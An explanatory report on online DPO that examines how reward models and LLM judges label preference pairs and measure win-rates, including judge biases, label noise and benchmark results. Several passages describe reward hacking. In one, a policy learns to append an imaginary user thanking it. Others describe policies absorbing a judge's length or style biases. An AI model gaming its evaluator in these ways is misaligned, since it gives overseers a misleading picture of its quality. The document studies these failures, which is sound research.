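# Reward Models and LLM Judges as Preference Labelers and Win-Rate Evaluators in Online DPO

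## Online DPO and the two jobs given to automatic judges

Online Direct Preference Optimization (online DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between its own responses. During training, the model writes two or more responses to a prompt, a judge picks a better and a worse one, and an update makes the model more likely to write the better response and less likely to write the worse one. The judge is nearly always another model. After training, a judge often has a second job, comparing the trained model's responses with those of a baseline. The share of comparisons the trained model wins is its win-rate, which papers on online DPO commonly use to report whether the training worked.

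### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

Researchers call the model being trained the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. Given a prompt, a policy assigns a probability to every possible response. Preference training usually starts from a model produced by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train a pretrained model to imitate good example responses. They then freeze a copy of the SFT model, called the reference policy, and use it to measure how much training has changed the policy.

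A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one marked preferred and the other rejected. These labels are only relative, so a model can learn from a well-labeled comparison even when both responses are wrong (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

Turning such marks into a training signal takes an assumption about where they come from. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of preferring one response to another is a logistic function of the difference in reward:

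$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal rewards give a 50% chance. A lead of one unit gives about 73%, and a lead of two units about 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding five units to both doesn't change it.

The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has two stages. Developers first fit a reward model, a network trained on human comparisons to estimate $r$. They then use reinforcement learning to train the policy to score highly, with a penalty for straying from the reference policy. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to combine the two stages into one.

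### The DPO loss

Their argument starts from the goal that RLHF already has, namely to maximize expected reward minus $\beta$ times the policy's divergence from the reference policy. That problem has an exact solution. The best policy takes the reference policy's probability for each response, multiplies it by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, and divides by a normalizing term $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to one. The result is easier to read with a shorthand for the log-ratio of a response, which compares its probability under some policy $\pi$ with its probability under the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

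$$\Delta_\pi(y) = \log \pi(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Solving for the reward then gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\Delta_{\pi^*}(y) + \log Z(x)\big]$$

where $\pi^*$ is the best policy. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ cheaply, since it sums over all possible responses. But it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences in reward between two responses to the same prompt, so it cancels. What remains is a formula for the probability of a preference in terms of the policy alone. Choosing the policy $\pi_\theta$ that makes the observed labels most likely then amounts to minimizing, on average over the pairs,

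$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\Delta_{\pi_\theta}(y_w) - \Delta_{\pi_\theta}(y_l)\big]\Big)$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one. The first log-ratio measures how much more likely the preferred response is under the policy than under the reference, and the second measures the same for the rejected response. The loss falls as the first log-ratio rises relative to the second. The coefficient $\beta$ converts differences in log-ratio into differences in reward. For one unit of reward difference, the policy must shift the log-odds between the two responses by ten at $\beta = 0.1$ but only by one at $\beta = 1$, so a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference.

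The following example illustrates the arithmetic with an invented pair of responses and $\beta = 0.1$. A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so negative values in the tens are normal.

| | Preferred response | Rejected response | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy log-probability | −42 | −45 | 3 |
| Reference log-probability | −44 | −43 | −1 |

The reference policy slightly favored the response that the judge rejected, while the policy now favors the one that the judge chose. The difference between the gaps is 3 − (−1) = 4. Multiplying by $\beta$ gives 0.4, and $\sigma(0.4)$ is about 0.60, so the loss is −log 0.60, or about 0.51. Before any training, the policy and the reference are identical, so the difference is zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. If the judge had preferred the other response, the loss would be about 0.91, and the next update would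 push the policy in the opposite direction. The formula has no term for how the label was produced or how reliable it is.

The size of the update also varies from pair to pair, because Rafailov and colleagues' gradient gives more weight to pairs that the policy's implied rewards put in the wrong order. In the example, the weight is about 0.40 with the original label and 0.60 with the reversed one.

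### Offline, online and semi-online training

The original DPO was an offline method. Rafailov and colleagues described a pipeline in which people label pairs of responses sampled from the reference policy, and training then uses that fixed dataset. They expected practitioners to reuse public preference datasets where possible. Such datasets compare responses that the policy did not write, or would no longer write after a few thousand updates.

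Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, distinguish online feedback from on-policy sampling, which people tend to conflate. Feedback is offline if the responses and labels are fixed before training, and online if a judge labels the current policy's responses during training. Sampling is on-policy if both responses come from the current policy, and off-policy if they come from anywhere else, including an earlier version of the same model. So a dataset sampled from the SFT model becomes off-policy after the first update.

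Other work uses these terms more loosely. Lambert notes that in work on preference data, "on-policy" often means only that the responses come from the current family of models. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in a footnote that many methods with "online" in their names are, strictly speaking, only partially online, because they collect data in batches between updates.

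An experiment in *Ultra-DPO* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the staleness matters. He and colleagues trained a policy offline on HH-RLHF, a public set of human comparisons from Anthropic. As the policy moved away from its reference, its accuracy on held-out preference pairs kept improving, but its win-rate against the reference rose, peaked and then fell. The policy therefore kept getting better at ranking other models' responses after its own responses had started to get worse, as measured by win-rate. However, close to the reference policy, before the decline, offline DPO won more often than RLHF did at a comparable distance, which He and colleagues interpret as a benefit of learning directly from human labels.

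Theory also supports using fresh samples. If the SFT model rarely writes good responses, comparisons among its responses provide little information about what good ones look like, and collecting more comparisons helps only slowly. After one decent update, the policy writes better responses, so the next batch of comparisons is more informative. In a simplified mathematical setting, Kim and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons on-policy DPO needs to reach an error of $\varepsilon$ grows like $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, while for any learner limited to samples from the starting policy it grows like $1/\varepsilon^2$. For an error of 0.01, those factors are about 5 and 10,000. The proof assumes a judge whose labels follow the true preference probabilities exactly, which no real training loop has.

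Between the two extremes lies semi-online training. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, define it by a single number $s$, the count of parameter updates between synchronizations. One copy of the model generates responses while another copy trains, and after every $s$ updates the generating copy receives the trained weights. With $s = 1$ training is fully online. With $s = \infty$ the copies synchronize only once, before training begins, and training is offline. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on real user prompts and measured win-rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark on which a judge compares responses with a fixed baseline's and a correction adjusts for length:

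| Training | $s$ | Win-rate, GPT-4-1106 as judge | Win-rate, GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 27.3% | 21.3% |
| Offline DPO | ∞ | 53.2% | 38.3% |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 81.6% | 59.4% |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | 78.7% | 60.7% |
| Online DPO | 1 | 83.1% | 60.1% |

Because the same reward model labeled the pairs in every row, the comparison isolates the effect of how fresh the responses were. Most of the gain is already present at values of $s$ well above 1, though $s = 100$ proved too unstable to use on these prompts. Fresh samples also help when the evaluator is not a model. On competition mathematics, where a program checks final answers against known solutions, offline DPO raised Math500 accuracy from 47.4% to 53.7%, and the online and semi-online runs reached between 57% and 59%.

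### One step of the loop

The training loop itself is short. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, give a version with every part spelled out:

1. Sample a batch of prompts from a fixed pool.
2. Have the current policy generate several candidate responses to each prompt.
3. Choose which candidates to pair up.
4. Ask the judge which response in each pair is better, and mark the pair accordingly.
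5. Update the policy with the DPO loss on the marked pairs, and go back to the start.

In their experiments, the loop ran for 625 steps with a batch size of 64 and four updates per sample, so the policy always learned from its current responses or very recent ones.

Implementations differ mostly in the third step, choosing the pair. Guo and colleagues sampled only two candidates, so those two always formed the pair. Oh and colleagues compared picking pairs at random with picking them by a measure of the policy's uncertainty. Lanchantin and colleagues reversed steps three and four. They scored all the candidates with a reward model, Athene-RM-8B, then paired the highest and lowest scorers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives this rule as the standard recipe. Under it, the judge's scores determine which pairs the policy trains on as well as how those pairs are labeled.

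The judge only has to choose between two responses. It need not be differentiable, or even a neural network, because no gradient passes through it. The responses depend on the policy's parameters, and the labels depend on the responses, so a full gradient would have to account for both. Guo and colleagues ignore this dependence and differentiate only the loss, treating the two responses and the label as fixed.

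### Why people rarely label inside the loop

A person could also make that choice, but it would take more money and time. Guo and colleagues, who used a prompted language model as the labeler and called the approach online AI feedback, saw changes in a policy's behavior after about 2,000 training steps, or roughly 256,000 samples. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, while a label from a frontier model costs less than a cent. At those rates, labeling 256,000 pairs would cost at least $256,000 with people and less than $2,560 with a model.

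Delay is arguably the harder problem. Oh and colleagues timed one cycle of generating responses, selecting pairs at random and updating the policy at about nine seconds. According to Lambert, commercial suppliers deliver human labels in weekly batches, under contracts that might last six weeks. By the time a batch arrived, the policy would have been updated many times since it generated the responses. People can still label responses between rounds of training, and developers of early versions of Claude and Llama 2 did train in several rounds, but that is closer to semi-online training with a very large $s$.

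In the terms of He and colleagues, offline DPO has genuine human labels on the wrong responses, while online DPO, which trains on fresh samples, has substitute labels on the right ones. The substitute labels come from a proxy judge, which may be a reward model or an LLM judge (a language model prompted to compare or score responses).

### The second job

To find out whether training helped, researchers usually have the trained policy and a baseline respond to the same held-out prompts, then ask a proxy judge which response to each prompt is better. If the policy wins on 310 of 500 prompts, its proxy win-rate is 62%. The baseline is often the SFT model that the policy started from, in which case 50% means no measurable change. This report later discusses what proxy win-rates can tell us about human preference.

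In this role the model is an evaluating judge, and in the training loop it is a labeling judge. One model can do both jobs. Guo and colleagues used PaLM 2-L to label the training pairs and a different model, Gemini Pro, to judge the test comparisons, in order to reduce the risk of over-fitting and reward hacking (gains in a judge's score that exploit its flaws). Lanchantin and colleagues likewise trained on Athene's scores and evaluated with two GPT-4 models, but they also used Athene's length-normalized scores on a held-out set to choose which checkpoint to evaluate.

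A paper's method section can give the wrong idea of which judge measured its win-rates. Oh and colleagues describe a separate LLM judge for evaluation in their method section, but in their experiments they measure win-rates with the proxy judge that each setting used for training. Their runs with GPT-5 models use that family "as both annotator and evaluator".

Automatic judges make errors in both jobs. Guo and colleagues checked both of their judges against human choices on three tasks, and each agreed with people only about 70% of the time. Some of the disagreement may come from noise in the human labels. But Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is noisy with little bias, while AI labels have little noise and a strong bias. Noise tends to average out over thousands of pairs, but a consistent bias does not. Evaluators can also give the same model very different win rates.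 The online DPO policy in the table above won 83.1% of its comparisons according to one GPT-4 model and 60.1% according to the other.

These two jobs raise the questions of what a policy learns from a labeler that is often right but makes consistent errors, and what a win-rate measures when the evaluator makes errors of its own.

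## How reward models and LLM judges choose between two responses

A reward model usually scores each response in a pair on its own, and the higher score wins. An LLM judge usually receives both responses in one prompt and names the better one. The order of the responses can sway a judge that sees them together, which can't happen when each is scored separately.

### Scoring each response separately

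Most reward models are scalar, meaning they output a single number for a prompt and one response. In each, a text encoder, which is a pretrained language model, turns each token into a vector that depends on the surrounding text. A small extra layer, the score head, converts one of these vectors into the score.

Developers train both parts on comparisons, using the Bradley-Terry model. For one preference pair, the loss is

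$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

This has the same form as the DPO loss, with the network's scores in place of the scaled log-ratios. EvalForge's *DeBERTa-v3 Preference Reward Model*, a small model that an individual developer released in 2026, comes with a worked example about what causes the seasons. The model gives a score of −1.09 to an answer about the tilt of the Earth's axis and −2.31 to one about the Earth moving closer to the Sun. The loss is about 0.26 if the tilt answer is labeled as better and about 1.48 if the other answer is, in which case training pushes the two scores toward each other. After a small correction for overconfidence, the 1.22 difference in scores becomes a 74% probability that the tilt answer is better.

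Both scores are negative, although one of the answers is right. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between scores, so a score of −1.09 means nothing on its own. EvalForge therefore warns against comparing scores across prompts or averaging them over a dataset.

A widely used older model is OpenAssistant's *reward-model-deberta-v3-large-v2* (2023), which Oh and colleagues chose as the weak judge in their experiments. Its encoder, *deberta v3 large*, has 24 layers, with 304 million parameters in its main body and 131 million in its token embeddings, so about 435 million in all. OpenAssistant trained it on four sets of comparisons and reported its accuracy on held-out pairs from each:

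| Validation data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| WebGPT (answers to questions, written with web search) | 61.6% |
| Summaries | 71.5% |
| Anthropic's HH-RLHF dialogues | 69.3% |
| Synthetic instructions and responses | 99.9% |

OpenAssistant suspects that the last figure is so high because some surface pattern in the synthetic pairs reveals which answer is preferred. On the other three sets, the model chose the wrong response in roughly 30% to 40% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

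Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the strong reward model in Oh and colleagues' experiments, uses the same loss and also scores one response at a time. It has about 18 times as many parameters and handles texts of up to 16,000 tokens. Liu, Zeng and colleagues focused mainly on the training data in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025). They collected 40 million public preference pairs and kept 26 million. People carefully labeled a small set, then language models labeled more pairs, using similar human-labeled examples in their prompts. After each round, the developers looked for new pairs resembling those the current reward model got wrong.

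They also tested how much each part of this process contributed. Filtering the extra pairs with language models alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. In a separate test, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses improved the score by 0.4 points, compared with 3.2 when they also had labeling guidelines, search engines and other tools. The value of human labels therefore depends heavily on how much checking goes into them.

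### Reading both responses together

Jiang, Ren and Lin (2023) argued in *LLM-Blender* that scoring responses separately can miss small differences between two good ones. Their pairwise ranker takes the prompt and both responses as one sequence, so its attention layers can compare the responses directly. PairRM, a later model from the same project, uses this design with the same DeBERTa encoder as OpenAssistant's model.

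The drawback is that the order of the responses can change the result, because the encoder represents each token's position. Jiang and colleagues shuffle the order during training to make the ranker more consistent, and run it on both orders at test time.

Pairwise comparison also takes more computation. To rank eight candidates, a scalar model needs eight runs, while comparing every pair in both orders takes 56. A single pass that keeps the winner of each comparison finds the best candidate in seven comparisons, but some online DPO recipes pair the best response with the worst, so they need to find the worst one too. Pairwise comparisons can also form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, whereas scalar scores always put the candidates in one order.

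LLM-Blender reports that PairRM agreed with 59.0% of human judgments on MT-Bench, a set of conversations for testing chatbots, and GPT-4 agreed with 63.9%. Random choice scored 34%, since people could also declare a tie. GPT-4's lead was fairly small, considering that PairRM has only 0.4 billion parameters.

### Prompting a language model to judge

An LLM judge needs no training on comparisons because developers put the standard of quality in its prompt. The prompt in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) has an introduction with instructions, optional worked examples, the text with two candidate responses, and an ending such as "Preferred Response=", so that the next token is the judge's choice.

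To compare summaries, Guo and colleagues give the LLM judge definitions of coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, then ask it to answer "1" or "2" for the better summary. They take the probabilities the model assigns to those two tokens, without having it generate an answer, and rescale them to sum to one. If "1" has a probability of 0.60 and "2" has 0.20, with the rest spread over other tokens, the judge prefers the first summary with a probability of 0.75.

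Oh and colleagues require their GPT-5 judges to return a single field containing 0 or 1, with no explanation and no option to declare a tie. A judge that leans 51% toward one response therefore gives the same output as one that leans 99%. An LLM judge can also score responses one at a time. Lee and colleagues tried this by asking for a rating from 1 to 10 and averaging the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each. A judge split evenly between 7 and 8 would give a score of 7.5.

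Small changes to a labeling judge's prompt can change what a policy learns. Guo and colleagues told one judge to prefer the shorter response when quality was similar, and another to look for the most helpful and shortest response. Average response length fell from about 120 tokens to about 90 with the first prompt and about 40 with the second. Human ratings of quality fell from 4.08 out of 5 to 3.72 and 3.26, though all three policies scored above the SFT model's 3.19.

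In early runs, the policy also learned to continue the conversation by adding an imaginary user who thanked it for its help. Guo and colleagues stopped this by telling the labeling judge to treat such responses as unhelpful, but they left that instruction out of the evaluating judge's prompt. The two prompts differed even more on harmlessness. The labeling judge chose the more helpful and harmless response, giving priority to harmlessness. The evaluating judge picked the more harmful response, and the researchers reversed its answer. The evaluation prompt doesn't mention helpfulness, so a policy that refused everything could do well under it.

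### Position bias and averaging over both orders

A judge has position bias if swapping the order of two responses changes its preference between them. Lee and colleagues found this bias especially in smaller LLM judges. They ran each comparison in both orders and averaged the probabilities, as Guo and colleagues later did.

Suppose response A is slightly better than B, so an unbiased judge prefers A with a probability of 62%, or log-odds of 0.5. Position bias then adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of whichever response comes first.

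| Position bias (log-odds) | Probability of A, shown first | Probability of A, shown second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| 1 | 82% | 38% | 60% |
| 4 | 99% | 3% | 51% |

The average favors A in every row, and always does if the bias is equally strong in both orders. But a real judge's bias varies with the text. The average would favor B if the bias toward B when B comes first exceeded the bias toward A when A comes first by more than 1.0, twice A's lead in quality. For that to happen, the bias would have to more than double between orders in the middle row, but increase by just over a quarter in the bottom row.

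Forced verdicts lose more information. In the lower two rows, a judge that returns only its top choice would pick A when A comes first and B when B comes first, so the votes cancel. Suppose position decides 95% of pairs this way and the judge is right on 90% of the others. Breaking the ties with a coin flip gives about 52% accuracy, no better than asking once in a random order. Asking twice does show which pairs to discard, but for 10,000 pairs it takes 20,000 calls to the judge and leaves only 500 pairs.

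An odd number of votes can't be split evenly between the two presentation orders, so a judge's preference for one position can bias the result. *Reels-RSI* (Lin, 2026) used language models to compare two versions of a system that makes short explainer videos, with three votes per topic in alternating order. The new version won 11 of 12 votes on the first set of topics. Lin then found that three judge models picked the second video shown between 62% and 81% of the time, and that the new version was shown second in two of every three votes. If the videos were equally good and a judge picked the second one 75% of the time, this schedule would give the new version a majority on about 66% of topics. When Lin put the new version in the less favored position, it still came out ahead, but three of eight topics were ties and its lead on the first set was no longer statistically significant.

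### Length and style

Averaging over both orders does not correct a bias toward length, since the longer response is still longer after the swap. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023) defines verbosity bias as a preference for longer answers that are no better, and warns that training on such preferences can produce needlessly long responses.

Guo and colleagues' online DPO policy wrote significantly longer responses than their other policies. To check whether length explained its success, they grouped summaries by length and had people rate them. Online DPO still scored higher than the other methods at the same length. Lee and colleagues' policies also wrote longer responses, whether trained on AI labels or human labels, and both kinds still beat the SFT model after a correction for length. Because training on human labels also led to longer responses, people's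 preferences can reward length too, and a judge that imitates them accurately would do the same.

Style causes a similar problem. RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, tests whether a model still picks the correct response when the incorrect one is more detailed or has more formatting. Liu and colleagues report accuracy in three conditions:

| Reward model | Correct response has the richer style | Same style | Incorrect response has the richer style |
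|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 88.9% | 71.9% | 42.1% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 92.2% | 76.5% | 47.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |

When style favored the incorrect response, the two larger models chose that response more than half the time. The newer 8B model did much better, but its accuracy still varied by about 22 points depending on the style. An LLM judge may also favor its own writing, a bias discussed in a later section.

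### Reasoning before the verdict

The judges described so far choose without writing anything. Lee and colleagues also tested a two-step version in which the judge first writes an explanation of which response is better. The researchers then append the explanation to the prompt and read the probabilities the judge assigns to "1" and "2". This consistently improved agreement with people, whereas detailed instructions and worked examples helped only on some tasks.

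A generative reward model writes an analysis of the responses before giving a score or verdict, and some developers train it specifically to judge. General-purpose reasoning models can also judge this way with only a prompt. Their advantage is clearest on JudgeBench, a set of difficult response pairs from tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, GPT-4o scored 59.8%, while OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini scored 74.8% with low reasoning effort and 86.2% with high.

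The advantage of a reasoning judge over a reward model depends on the subject. At high reasoning effort, o3-mini judged every coding pair correctly, while the Qwen3-8B reward model got 73.8% right. On knowledge questions, o3-mini scored 67.5%, slightly below the reward model's 70.1%. This may be because a judge can work out whether code is correct, but extra reasoning can't supply missing facts.

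Training a model to reason about its verdicts doesn't guarantee a better judge. J1-Llama-70B, a generative reward model, scored 60.0% on JudgeBench, while the much smaller Qwen3-8B reward model scored 73.4%. Taking a majority vote over 32 of J1-Llama-70B's verdicts raised its accuracy on human preferences only from 66.3% to 67.0%.

Reasoning also slows the judge down, because it has to generate an explanation for every comparison, while a scalar model needs one pass per response. Oh and colleagues ran their GPT-5 judges with minimal reasoning effort, so their results don't show how well those models could label with more reasoning.

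### What a judge was trained to measure

A reward model's name or accuracy figure may not reveal which preference it learned. Oh and colleagues use Beaver-7B as a "safety-specific" judge, and their configuration table lists it as beaver-7b-v1.0-reward. The Beaver models come from Safe RLHF, a 2023 method that trains a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harmlessness. The word "reward" in the judge's full name suggests that it is the helpfulness model. If so, its win-rates on their harmlessness prompts mainly measure how helpful the responses look, and calling them a safety signal is misleading.

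Models from the same project can also learn from different kinds of data. The ranker in Jiang and colleagues' paper learned from automatic measures of how closely a response resembles a reference answer, whereas PairRM, which has the same design, learned from six datasets of human preferences.

Accuracy figures also depend on whose labels a test uses. EvalForge trained its model on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which a language model supplied the preferences. The model scored 70.3% on held-out pairs from that dataset, while OpenAssistant's larger model, trained on different data, scored 60.1%. But on RewardBench 2, a newer and broader benchmark, EvalForge's model averaged 25.3, about what guessing would give, and OpenAssistant's averaged 32.0. The developer also compared EvalForge's model with 15 votes from one person, and it matched only six. Fifteen votes are too few to establish much, but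 the result fits the developer's conclusion that the model predicts UltraFeedback's preferences and doesn't transfer well to other data.

### Agreement with people and benchmark scores

To measure agreement, researchers turn each of the judge's probabilities into a choice and count how often it matches the human one. The figures of about 70% from Guo and colleagues break down as follows:

| Judge | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
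|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 69.3% | 72.0% | 69.3% |
| PaLM 2-L | 73.2% | 69.1% | 69.8% |

These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how often two people agree, which Guo and colleagues don't report. In their 2022 InstructGPT paper, Ouyang and colleagues found that their labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. On MT-Bench, with ties excluded, Zheng and colleagues (2023) found 81% agreement between people and 85% between GPT-4 and people. Agreement therefore depends a lot on which pairs are compared. Lee and colleagues, for example, tested judges on summaries using only comparisons in which the annotator was confident, which probably raised agreement.

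Comparing a judge's 70% agreement with a single annotator to the 73% agreement between two people overstates how good the judge is. Suppose that each person independently gives the majority's answer with the same probability on every pair. If two people agree 73% of the time, that probability is about 84%. A judge that always matched the majority would then agree with a single annotator about 84% of the time, while a judge with 70% agreement would match the majority on only about 80% of pairs. This estimate is rough because the datasets differ, but it suggests that noise in human labels doesn't explain all of the disagreement.

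More recent judges still score close to 70% on this kind of test. On PPE Preference, a benchmark of real human preferences, Liu and colleagues report 67.7% for GPT-4o and 70.6% for their Qwen3-8B reward model. Their best model in regular release, built on Llama-3.1-8B, scored 77.3%.

Other benchmarks use pairs where one answer is clearly better, so that disagreement between people matters less. On most of *RewardBench 2*, a judge picks the best of four responses, so guessing scores 25%. The same paper, also titled *RewardEval*, reports that models score about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench. The scores below are from mid-2025 or earlier, and newer judges have passed the best of them on both benchmarks.

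| Judge | Type | RewardBench 2 | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | Scalar, 0.4B | 32.0 | – |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Scalar, 8B | 78.2 | 73.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar, 8B | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4o | LLM judge | 64.9 | 59.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | LLM judge | 64.7 | 64.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | LLM judge | 76.5 | – |
| o3-mini, high effort | LLM judge that reasons first | – | 86.2 |

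A reward model's average benchmark score can hide large differences between categories. The Qwen3-8B reward model averaged 78.2 on RewardBench 2, but it scored 94.0 on safety and only 49.1 on precise instruction following, which tests whether a response obeys exact instructions in the prompt. As a labeler, it would probably be much less reliable on prompts with such instructions than its average suggests. Training experiments are needed to determine whether a higher benchmark score leads to a better-trained policy.

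## What the DPO loss learns from a judge's labels

When a judge labels the pairs, the DPO loss gets all its information about quality from those labels. Training therefore fits the policy to the judge's preferences, which may differ from people's. How much the judge's errors matter depends on whether they are random or consistent, and on whether the labels record how much better one response was than the other.

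### The policy that fits the judge best

Take two responses to one prompt, and suppose the judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $P_J$. The policy has an implied preference too, which depends on its margin:

$$h = \beta\,\big[\Delta_{\pi_\theta}(y_1) - \Delta_{\pi_\theta}(y_2)\big]$$

A label in favor of $y_1$ gives a loss of $-\log\sigma(h)$, and a label in favor of $y_2$ gives $-\log\sigma(-h)$. Over many labels the average loss is

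$$-P_J\log\sigma(h) - (1-P_J)\log\sigma(-h)$$

Its slope is $\sigma(h) - P_J$, so the loss is lowest when the policy's implied preference equals the judge's. If the judge draws its labels from a Bradley-Terry model with reward $r_J$, then $P_J = \sigma(r_J(x,y_1) - r_J(x,y_2))$, and the best margin is the difference in the judge's reward. Only one policy has the right margin for every pair:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r_J(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

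This is the RLHF solution from the first section, with the judge's reward in place of the hidden human one. Human preferences affect it only through the judge. At $\beta = 0.1$, raising a response's $r_J$ by one unit multiplies its odds against another response by exp(10), or about 22,000. If training reached this optimum, small differences in the judge's reward would therefore have a very large effect on the policy's response probabilities.

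Zhang and Ranganath (2025) point out in *Preference learning made easy* that, before training reaches the optimum, a lower DPO loss need not mean a higher win-rate. With offline data, an update can improve the ranking of two responses in the dataset while making a worse response outside it more likely. Fresh samples reduce this problem.

The derivation also requires the judge's preferences to be consistent with one another. Under Bradley-Terry, a judge that prefers A to B 60% of the time and B to C 70% of the time must prefer A to C about 78% of the time. An LLM judge may not follow this rule, and may even prefer C to A. In that case, no reward function reproduces its choices, and the best policy depends on which pairs the training loop samples.

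*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He et al., 2026) studies what happens when each round's policy also supplies the next round's samples and reference policy. It mainly analyzes Identity Preference Optimization (IPO, described below), a relative of DPO. When updates are aggressive and samples are mostly on-policy, the policy can oscillate if preferences are cyclic, or collapse onto a few responses if they are consistently ordered. The paper finds similar behavior in DPO.

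The formula for $\pi^*$ shows why collapse is possible. If every round reaches its optimum and the resulting policy becomes the next reference, $n$ rounds multiply the original probabilities by $\exp(n\,r_J/\beta)$. Ten rounds at $\beta = 0.1$ have the same effect as one round at $\beta = 0.01$. Lanchantin and colleagues kept the reference fixed in some runs and updated it along with the generating copy in others, so the same $\beta$ can allow very different amounts of drift.

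### Random errors weaken the signal

Suppose now that something flips each label with probability $e$, whatever the responses contain. A preference of $p$ becomes

$$p' = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p)$$

With 30% of labels flipped, preferences of different strengths change as follows:

| Preference before flips | Log-odds | Preference after flips | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 54% | 0.16 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 62% | 0.49 |
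| 99% | 4.60 | 70% | 0.83 |

Label errors shrink the log-odds, but the same response stays favored as long as $e$ is below one half, because the formula rearranges to $p' - \tfrac12 = (1-2e)(p - \tfrac12)$. The log-odds shrink most for strong preferences. A policy trained on these labels stays closer to its reference than one trained on clean labels, somewhat as if $\beta$ were larger, but it moves in the same direction.

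*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) analyzes a version of DPO corrected for flipped labels, in a simplified setting where the starting policy covers the relevant kinds of response. In that setting, the corrected version needs roughly $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many pairs as DPO needs with clean labels, where $e$ is the flip rate. That factor is about 6 when $e$ is 30% and 25 when it is 40%.

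They also trained GPT2-large to write positive film reviews, using 10,000 pairs and treating a sentiment classifier as the true reward. With clean labels, DPO's average reward stayed at 0.99 from the first check at 200 steps to the end at 1,000. With 40% of labels flipped, it was 0.93 at 200 steps, 0.72 at 400 and 0.88 at 1,000. The run drew 16,000 examples from the 10,000 pairs, so the policy saw some wrong labels more than once and may have fitted them individually. An online loop draws new pairs, which should make this harder.

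### Consistent errors become part of the target

A bias toward length behaves differently and can make the judge favor the worse response. Suppose a judge adds a fixed bonus $b$ per token to the true reward $r$, so that $r_J = r + bL$, where $L$ is the response's length. Suppose also that one response is 100 tokens shorter than the other but better by one unit of true reward, which means that people prefer it 73% of the time. With $b = 0.015$, the longer response gets a relative bonus of 1.5. The judge's log-odds for the better response are then 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so it picks that response only 38% of the time.

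Collecting more labels doesn't fix this, because the estimate converges to 38% when the correct value is above 50%. The estimate is within about five percentage points of 38% with 100 labels, and within half a point with 10,000. The optimum now contains an extra factor of $\exp(bL/\beta)$. At $\beta = 0.1$, this factor makes a response 16% more likely relative to the others for every additional token, apart from any difference in quality.

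The length bonus also distorts correct verdicts. If the better response were 100 tokens longer instead of shorter, the judge would pick it 92% of the time, whereas people pick it 73% of the time. If the two cases are equally common, the judge picks the better response in 65% of comparisons. A judge with no length bias that flips about 17% of its verdicts at random would have the same accuracy, but it would still pick the better response more often than not in every pair. Two judges with the same accuracy can therefore train policies toward quite different targets.

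The direction of such a shift can vary with the task. In *Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), online DPO with an LLM judge's labels produced responses averaging 654 characters on helpfulness prompts, compared with 275 for offline DPO. On harmlessness prompts, the online responses were shorter, averaging 45 characters compared with 115. These lengths don't prove that the judge was wrong, since people might also prefer longer helpful answers and shorter refusals. But a bias toward longer responses can't fully explain the results, and a fixed length penalty wouldn't correct both tasks.

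### When the higher score always wins

The derivation of the optimum assumed that a judge draws its labels at random, with probabilities that reflect its scores. Labeling with a reward model usually means always preferring the higher-scoring response, which discards the margin. A response that leads by 0.01 gets the same label as one that leads by 5, although random draws would favor the first about 50% of the time and the second about 99%.

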